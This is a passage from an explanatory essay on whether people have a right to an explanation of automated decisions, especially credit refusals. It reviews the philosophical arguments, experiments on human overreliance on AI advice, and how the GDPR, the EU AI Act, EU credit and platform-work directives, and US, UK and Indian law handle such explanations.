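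The argument is strongest for governments and for companies that do a government's work, such as platforms that enforce copyright law. Lazar says that most companies only have the community's permission to operate, and that the same procedural standards may not apply to them. His argument would therefore show that Robodebt was wrong, but it might not give the refused loan applicant a right to an explanation. Robodebt illustrates why he wants the public to see how a system works as a whole. Each recipient could dispute one bill, but the class action he describes showed that the government should not have used the averaging rule on anyone.

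In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk shares this concern with public scrutiny, arguing that individuals remain dependent in troubling ways even when governments publish information about their systems or tell people what would have changed a decision. Someone who learns that she would have received a benefit if her income had been 50 euros lower still has no say over the income limit.

### Consent and consideration

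Kim and Routledge's *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* starts from informed consent. Companies ask for consent when they collect data, but often can't say then what a model will later do with it. For instance, the American retailer Target inferred from a high-school student's online activity that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes, which led her father to complain to a manager. Whatever she agreed to when she visited the website, she almost certainly didn't expect this.

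Kim and Routledge conclude that consent to such open-ended uses is incomplete unless the company also gives people some assurance that they can trust it. Their other premise is that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards uniquely helps to provide this assurance. They distinguish a remedial explanation, for someone harmed or wronged by a decision, from an updating explanation, which helps people decide whether to opt out. One of their examples is the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019. Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said that it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think she should have been told how the system produced her result, including which features it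 used.

Explanations may not be "unique", since an independent audit or a promise of compensation might also give people reason to trust a company. Some customers would probably find a free human review more reassuring than an explanation. The argument is also hard to extend to people who never consented, such as criminal defendants, or who had no real choice, such as people who live on benefits, even though they may need explanations most.

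In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) shift attention from what decision-makers tell people to how they decide. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, some about handling evidence and others practical, and that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties. On evidence, they discuss accuracy, ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence.

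A duty of consideration is different from a right to be told. Suppose the applicant encloses proof that she has paid off her debts. If the lender's staff weigh it and then refuse her in a one-line letter, they have considered her case without explaining their decision. If a network ignores the proof and a second program writes her a fluent letter about her debt, she gets an explanation, of a sort, but nobody has considered her evidence. An opaque model makes the duty hard to fulfil because the staff can't tell whether the proof made any difference. Grant and colleagues treat violations of these duties as a strong reason against opaque systems, but not as grounds for an absolute ban. Unlike a right to receive explanations, their approach also explains what is wrong with a careless decision that the applicant never hears about.

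### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is a moral right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider three versions: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public power must be justified by reasons citizens can accept, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want.

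The loan case gives their view some support. The applicant needs only to see the lender's file to find the missing year in her records, and a right to see one's data is much easier to respect than a right to an explanation. Seeing the file is enough because the lender uses only three inputs. If it used 3,000, she would have to check them all, and it would help her to know which ones mattered. Audits are also better than individual explanations at finding discrimination.

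Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity seems a weak objection. A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year and gets 3% of them wrong has wrongly refused 3,000. If an explanation is the only way to expose just one in ten of those errors, that is still 300 people. Many familiar rights, such as a defendant's right to see the prosecution's evidence, matter most to a minority whom nobody can identify in advance. It matters more whether a less burdensome safeguard would find the same 300 people.

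They also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in the social and natural sciences. For example, a government may plan flood defences with climate models that hardly any resident could follow, and few people think each resident has a right to have the models explained. This objection applies less to Vredenburgh than to most supporters because her argument covers any opaque institution, whether or not it uses algorithms.

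Some scholars would rather focus on safeguards other than explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* draws on the philosophy of explanation to argue that the information people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn that individual rights in privacy law have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. A single parent whose benefits have stopped may not have the time or energy to use even a good explanation. If governments paid for them, the free experts Vredenburgh proposes would relieve some of this burden.

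Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) challenge the right using Vredenburgh's own standard of self-advocacy. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. In some decisions, decision-makers can't fix the criteria in advance and have to discover them along the way. Cordasco and Véliz hold that reliability and verifiability then conflict with accuracy, for both people and AI systems.

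Hiring someone to start a new research group is probably a decision of this kind. A panel may realise only during the interviews that it needs a person who can work with a difficult partner institution. If it had to choose by criteria that outsiders could check, it might rely on degrees and publication counts and pick a worse candidate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right by itself, because a general duty to give full explanations would make such decisions worse. They still think organisations sometimes owe full explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness and trust.

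How much this weakens Vredenburgh's argument depends on how many important decisions are open-ended. Eligibility for a disability benefit should not be open-ended, because the law sets the criteria. Lending is harder to classify, because the lender knows it wants borrowers who repay but may have to discover which facts predict repayment. Vredenburgh already accepts vague explanations for some competitive benefits, which would include many of the hiring decisions where the conflict is most plausible. Cordasco and Véliz therefore have a good argument against a right to explanation that covers every important decision, but a much weaker one against a right limited to entitlements and punishments.

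### Is an accurate model enough?

A. J. London would put accuracy before explanation in medicine. Durán and Jongsma (2021), whom Buijsman also discusses, similarly say that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from an opaque system if the system is reliable. Their standard of reliability requires more than a high test score. A program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces might do well in testing, but it would fail their standard because experts know that face shape is not a sound indicator of criminality.

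Maya Krishnan (2020) questions several reasons given for requiring explanations. Krishnan argues that people can have good grounds for believing an output if the process behind it is reliable, and that they can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups and correct it without seeing inside the model. When a doctor and a model disagree, Krishnan thinks it is enough for the doctor to know which features the model took into account.

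Lazar replies that medicine is a special case. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. None of this holds reliably for lenders or welfare agencies. A lender may profit from refusing someone who would have repaid, if checking her case costs more than the loan would earn. The lender's accuracy figure also leaves out the people it refused, who have the most reason to complain.

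Buijsman replies that what counts is how well people decide with the model's help, an argument meant to persuade even someone who cares only about results. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people did slightly worse with an accurate model than without it. Buijsman attributes this to stubbornness, because participants usually kept their own answer when the model disagreed.

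A simple formula, which Buijsman doesn't use, suggests that something else was going on too. Take a task with two possible answers. Let h be the person's accuracy alone, a the model's accuracy, and s the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. In every disagreement exactly one of them is right, and the cases where only the model is right outnumber those where only the person is right by a − h. If people switch without regard to who is right, their final accuracy is

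h + s(a − h).

With the experiment's figures (h = 0.555, a = 0.86 and s = 0.28), even participants who switched rarely and at random should have reached about 64%, but Schemmer and colleagues recorded 53.9%. Either participants tended to switch when the model was wrong, or the model did worse than 86% on the reviews they saw, or the two groups differed from the start. The experiment is still evidence that a good model can fail to help people, but the reason is less clear than Buijsman implies.

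The formula also treats h as fixed, but people may stop trying when they have a good model. As Buijsman reports, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, spent less time on the task and clicked less. Experience improved performance with the weaker system and reduced it with the stronger one. Suppose careful recruiters are right 70% of the time on their own and careless ones 55%, and both switch to the system's answer in half of all disagreements. Careful recruiters would then be right 72.5% of the time with the weaker system, and careless ones only 70% with the stronger system.

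Telling people how accurate a model is doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Experience with the model made somewhat more difference. After feedback, agreement settled at around 75% for a model that had been right 55% of the time, and at 85–90% for one that had made no mistakes. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found overreliance in a game with financial risks, where people followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment.

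Professionals make similar mistakes with chatbots. In a 2023 study that Buijsman cites, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on tasks with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Those who used it did 40% better at product innovation, though their ideas were less varied as a group. On business problems for which the model lacked some of the context, they did 23% worse than colleagues who worked alone. Users who had a short training session did 29% worse, compared with 16% for users without training. Later models are far more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to how consultants would do today. But better models may also make people less careful, as happened with the recruiters.

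A defender of accuracy could say the lender should remove the person and let the model decide. In the formula, s would then equal 1 and the final accuracy would be a. Buijsman admits that if an opaque system leads to better results, his argument from results gives no reason to reject it. The remaining reason to require explanations is the need to correct mistakes later. Someone can accept every fact in her file and still dispute the reasoning, but not if nobody knows what it was. Developers can sometimes work out what went wrong without an explanation. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the colour and shape made the cause fairly obvious. Buijsman expects most errors to be subtler, but concedes that hopes of using explanations to make targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking.

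None of these experiments establishes a right to an explanation, or even shows that explanations would have helped. Testing whether they help requires trials that compare people who receive explanations with people who don't.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

The charity RSA's blog post *Computer says no part 2 explainability* (2018) anticipated Buijsman's view that decisions must be explainable even if the systems behind them are not. Unlike Buijsman, who wants explanations that don't rely on the system's prediction, the post would let a bank base its decision on that prediction, as long as the bank disclosed the prediction and the system's accuracy so that people could challenge them.

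In his hospital example, a system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and the tests that would most reduce the doctors' uncertainty, but leaves the diagnosis to them. They base it on test results they know how to interpret, so they can explain it to the patient or a colleague. If the system suggests a useless test, the hospital loses some time and money, but the doctors are not left with a verdict they can't assess. They still need to be good enough at choosing tests to notice when the system has missed one.

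In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. The system therefore could not influence the radiologist's judgement, and the screening found more cancers with less work than the usual reading by two radiologists. Doctors can explain the eventual diagnosis from the follow-up tests. But they may be unable to explain why a woman whom only the AI flagged was called in for them, and Buijsman acknowledges that a false alarm can do harm. Whether the arrangement passes his test depends on whether the diagnosis or the call for further tests counts as the final decision.

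His closest parallel to lending is a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019. An AI system scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those that score high enough, with regular checks on accuracy. Every other claim goes to an employee, who is told only that the case is complicated and evaluates it without AI. Employees approve many of these claims. When they reject one, they can give their own reasons, and people whose claims succeed rarely want an explanation.

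A lender could copy this by having its model approve the clearest applications and a loan officer decide on the rest without seeing the score. A refused applicant could then ask the officer for reasons, which would give her much of what Vredenburgh wants. It would also fit the duty of consideration, since someone would have read her file. But officers would soon realise that they received only the files the model had not approved, and might become suspicious of all of them. The model would still decide who gets money within minutes and who waits three weeks for a human review. If recent immigrants nearly always ended up in the slower group, each officer could give honest reasons for each refusal, but nobody could explain the pattern. To find and correct it, the lender or a regulator would have to examine how the model sorts applicants, so even under Buijsman's proposal someone outside the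 loan office needs an account of the model.

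## What explanations does the law require?

Some laws already entitle the refused applicant to an explanation, whether or not philosophers agree that she has a moral right to one. In the United States, a lender must give its main reasons for refusing her even if it never used a computer. In the European Union, the duties described here apply only when software played a part in the decision. The size of that part determines which law covers her, and so what explanation she can get.

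### The European dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

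Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22 when they obtain the data. Article 15 lets people ask for this information, including after a decision. All three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences for the person. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which lists a right to an explanation of the decision among the suitable safeguards. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a regulation but do not create rights by themselves.

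In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They distinguished explanations of a whole model from explanations of individual decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to inform people before it makes any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it should mean the same thing. The European Parliament had also wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators kept it only in the recital, so its omission from the binding text looked deliberate.

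Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who gets it, for instance in contesting a decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because someone who knows how a fixed model works and what data went into it can work out the result. The applicant could do this with the lender's two-line rule, but not with a large neural network.

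Opinion gradually moved towards Selbst and Powles's view. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, says the debate has shifted in favour of a right to explanation. It cites the opinion in which Advocate General Priit Pikamäe advised the EU's Court of Justice on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

In that case (C-634/21), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. If the Court had accepted this, the duty to disclose the logic would have fallen on the lender, which did not know it. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.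 The agency must then explain the score, even though the lender refuses the loan.

The judgment does not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the special GDPR duties on automated decisions to apply. A loan officer who refuses every applicant who scores below 20 without opening the file is clearly relying on the score strongly. An officer who reads each file for ten minutes and overrules the score in one case out of eight is probably not.

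### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

SCHUFA established who has to answer, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what they have to tell people. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a customer, known in the case as CK, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

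CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It lost in October 2019. The court found that CK could not understand from the company's answer how it had predicted her behaviour. The company had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly explain why an operator had refused her a contract for 10 euros a month.

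The 2019 decision was final, but the company sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, held that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court now had to work out what exactly the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who produced a demanding list:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
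- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

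On 27 February 2025, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It relied partly on translations of the word "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "important" in the Polish. The Court decided that the information should be all of these. Its more important argument was that the right exists so that people can give their point of view on a decision and contest it, which they can't do if they don't understand the reasons for it. This reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's argument, and the ruling largely ends the dispute for decisions that fall under Article 22.

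The controller must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the data were used. The controller has this duty even if its system is complicated.

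According to the Court, a company also cannot comply by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So a company that sent CK only the formula on the expert's list would still have broken the law. The Court suggested that a national court could instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it did not make such a statement compulsory. The hypothetical lender might write, "With a credit history of 24 months, your score would have been 24 and we would have granted the loan." Because the lender's formula is so short, sending it with a sentence on each term might well be enough too.

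The applicant whose credit bureau lost a year of her records would also need to check her data. The Court pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 lets people see their personal data and verify that they are correct. It said this entitled CK to see the profile the company had given the operator, if it differed from the one sent to her, and that the company had to explain the difference.

CK has less power to check whether the explanation is true. The words "actually applied" rule out an invented account, but the Court did not guarantee her access to the formula or other customers' scores to test the explanation. Cordasco and Véliz's condition that others can check an explanation independently is therefore only partly met, mainly because authorities and courts can demand more than she can.

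The Court also left disputes over secrecy to those bodies. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that a member state can't decide such cases in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It may allow only part of the information, but the person should not be refused an explanation altogether. Companies probably have less at risk than they fear, because their most valuable secret is usually the formula, which the Court does not generally expect them to send.

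In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the duty to explain credit scores after the judgment. This duty may be harder to enforce than to interpret. CK won in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what she should receive.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends explanations to some decisions that people make with a system's help. The right entered the act "relatively quietly", as AlgoSoc puts it, while legislators argued over prohibited uses and generative AI. The official text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, places the duty on the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, as opposed to the provider that develops it. Three conditions must hold:

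1. The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act.
2. The decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
3. The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, school admissions and public benefits. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, notes that the annex also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

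The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender might tell the applicant that a loan officer saw a score of 12, that officers approve fewer than one in a hundred applications scoring below 20, and that her short credit history and her debt were decisive. She would learn more than the GDPR judgment requires about how the officer used the model, but perhaps less about how the model reached its score.

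Article 86 of the AI Act has several exemptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Other EU or national laws can also restrict the right, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that reading, the GDPR would cover fully automated refusals, and the AI Act would cover refusals by an officer who consulted a model.

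BEUC also wants the explanation to help people discover breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. This would strengthen the right, but it is an ambitious reading of the text, because a lender can accurately describe the main elements of a decision without mentioning how anyone tested the training data. BEUC has asked for official guidelines on this, and for deployers to explain such decisions without being asked.

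### Did the Digital Omnibus postpone Article 86?

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the European Union published an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that the general date did not change, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies to check the date of each duty instead of assuming that all of them were postponed.

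It is much less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk has been postponed until December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

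The rule for older systems is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules begin, the act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Deployers count as operators, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Every credit-scoring system in use today was on the market before the rules begin in December 2027. Read literally, the rule means no private lender owes anyone an explanation under Article 86 until then, and a lender that never redesigns its system may never owe one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

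The grace period can arguably be read more narrowly. A recital in the amendment describes it mainly as sparing unchanged systems new requirements and certification, and a letter explaining a decision to an applicant needs no certification. But the wording of Article 111 is broad, so a court would have to limit it to reach the narrower reading.

People may also not know that they are subject to a high-risk system. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell them, but this duty has been postponed, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records a grace period for it. Article 86 therefore began to apply sixteen months before the notice that would prompt most people to use it. For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR or the newer consumer credit rules.

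### Changes to Article 22, and rules for credit and platform work

The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate part of the omnibus package published in November 2025. The new text would state when controllers may take fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify automatic refusals, but people could still contest them. The proposal is not law, so the existing Article 22 and the Court's judgments on it still apply. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd AG expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027.

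Two sector-specific directives avoid much of the difficulty with the word "solely". The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask for a review. When the lender refuses an application, it must tell the consumer about the automated processing and these rights without being asked.

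This is probably the refused applicant's best route in the EU. It is enough that automated processing played a part, so she doesn't have to show that the loan officer merely followed the model. It may also make Article 86 largely irrelevant to ordinary consumer loans, since that article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent right. Article 86 would matter more for school admissions, public benefits and most jobs.

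The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, whether they are employed or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Workers can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Both directives work through national law, so what people can claim in practice depends on how and when each country has implemented them.

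### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required creditors to give reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing an application. The requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, and applies whatever technology the creditor uses. The creditor must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either give the reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days.

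A creditor must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It can't write only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The creditor must disclose a factor that really counted, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't understand its connection with creditworthiness. But the creditor doesn't have to describe how or why the factor counted.

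If the hypothetical lender were American, it could therefore give "length of credit history" as its whole explanation. The applicant could then notice the missing year, but she would not learn that the threshold is 24 months or that six more months would get her the loan. Dun & Bradstreet Austria entitles a European applicant to more detail, but only if the decision was automated enough for Article 22 to apply, whereas the American duty covers far more refusals.

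The commentary also describes ways to identify the principal reasons when a scorecard awards points for each factor. One is to compare the applicant's points with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants averaged 30 points for income, 25 for credit history and 20 for debt, and the refused applicant got 28, 10 and 15. Her shortfalls are 2, 15 and 5, so the creditor would name credit history first and debt second. The method is harder to apply when factors interact. In the lender's rule, credit history earns no points itself and only changes how much debt counts, so either factor could explain the refusal.

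A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps people correct wrong data. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and explain that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Employers who reject a job applicant because of such a report must also name the agency.

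### The consumer bureau's withdrawn guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a creditor may not use an algorithm so complex that the creditor can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. This came close to banning unexplainable credit models. Robbins also recommends banning unexplainable models for decisions that need reasons.

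A second CFPB circular (2023) addressed the checklist of sample reasons that accompanies Regulation B. Creditors had treated the list as sufficient, but models now use data that its drafters never considered. The bureau said creditors can't choose the closest listed reason if it doesn't reflect the actual one. For instance, if a card company cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

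The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. This followed an internal memorandum from the acting director, Russell Vought, which the CFPB describes as prohibiting improper use of guidance. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the reasoning was that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal was therefore not a finding that the circular had misread the law.

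The duty to give reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, which contain no exception for complicated models, so a court could still reach the 2022 conclusion without the circular. Lenders now have less reason, though, to fear that the bureau will enforce it. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the changes include new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. The November 2025 proposal behind the amendments covered those programmes, discrimination shown by unequal effects, and statements that discourage applicants. It did not cover the notices of reasons.

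### California and Colorado

Outside credit and consumer reports, no general federal law gives Americans a right to have automated decisions explained, but two states have tried to create one. California's privacy agency has adopted rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

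On request, a business must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output, and how the business used that output in its decision. It may withhold trade secrets and, unlike in the EU, doesn't have to submit the disputed material to an authority first. The state's privacy law excludes personal information that federal financial-privacy law covers, so the rules won't help many bank loan applicants, who must rely on Regulation B instead. Job applicants and tenants are more likely to benefit.

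Colorado went further in 2024 with a law on high-risk AI systems that included a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026, and critics complained about its scope and cost (Byte Back, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that singled out the law and created a task force to challenge state AI laws (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). A federal court temporarily blocked the Colorado law's enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

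Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments, both key requirements of the original according to Morrison Foerster (2026), but still requires explanations. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. The organisation must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. After an adverse outcome, it must explain the technology's role and offer meaningful human review (DLA Piper, 2026). The explanation is due within 30 days, according to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* (2026). An adverse outcome can be a refusal or a materially worse price.

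The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosures by the same date. Those rules matter because a disclosure such as "the model gave you a low score and we relied on it" describes the technology's role without telling the applicant anything she can check.

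Suppose a loan officer understands the model's score, reads the rest of the file and has the authority to overrule the score, but usually follows it. California's rules would not apply because a person still makes the decision, but Colorado's law would apply because the score materially influences it. A business could avoid California's duty to explain by adding a competent reviewer to the process, which might be good for applicants even though they would lose the explanation.

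### The United Kingdom and India

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. They allow most significant decisions to be made without meaningful human involvement, with safeguards. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take Dun & Bradstreet Austria into account when they interpret that phrase, but it does not bind them.

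India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 does not give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. From May 2027, when its main duties begin, people can ask for a summary of their data and of what an organisation does with them, and can have errors corrected. An organisation that uses personal data to make a decision about someone must also ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. The refused applicant could get her missing year restored, but could not use this act to ask why a short history counts against her. She would have to rely on banking rules instead. The Reserve Bank of India expects banks to give the main reasons in writing when they refuse a loan.

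India's data law is fairly close to what Karlan and Kugelberg's argument would support, since it protects the accuracy of the data held about a person but does not regulate the reasoning behind a decision. It would have done little for CK, whose problem was a rating that contradicted the score she had received.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Who owes the explanation | What they must tell people | Main exemptions and limits | Status in December 2026 |
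|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | Controller | Procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | Decisions with real human involvement; authorities or courts weigh trade secrets case by case | In force; changes to Article 22 under negotiation |
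| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on output from a high-risk system in Annex III | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure; rights that other EU law already provides; possibly all older systems | Formally applies since 2 August 2026; practical effect before December 2027 doubtful |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Lender | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 | National rules due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
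| Platform Work Directive | Decision that an automated system took or supported | Digital labour platform | Explanation of the decision; written reasons for suspensions, closures and refused pay | Services that do not organise people's work | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Adverse action on credit, with or without software | Creditor | Specific principal reasons | No need to explain how a factor counted; different rules for larger business borrowers | In force; 2022 circular on complex algorithms withdrawn |
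| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Business that the state privacy law covers | Purpose, logic, and how the business used the output | Trade secrets; data under federal financial-privacy law | In force; compliance with this part due by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that automated technology materially influenced | Deployer | The technology's role in the decision | Technology without material influence | Takes effect 1 January 2027, unless litigation delays it |
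| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Controller | Information about the decision; on request, the logic involved | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| India's data protection act | Request for access to personal data | Organisation that decides how to use the data | Summary of the data and their use, but no reasons for decisions | No right to an explanation; banking rules cover loan refusals | Main duties begin in May 2027 |

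## How can a decision be explained without opening the model?

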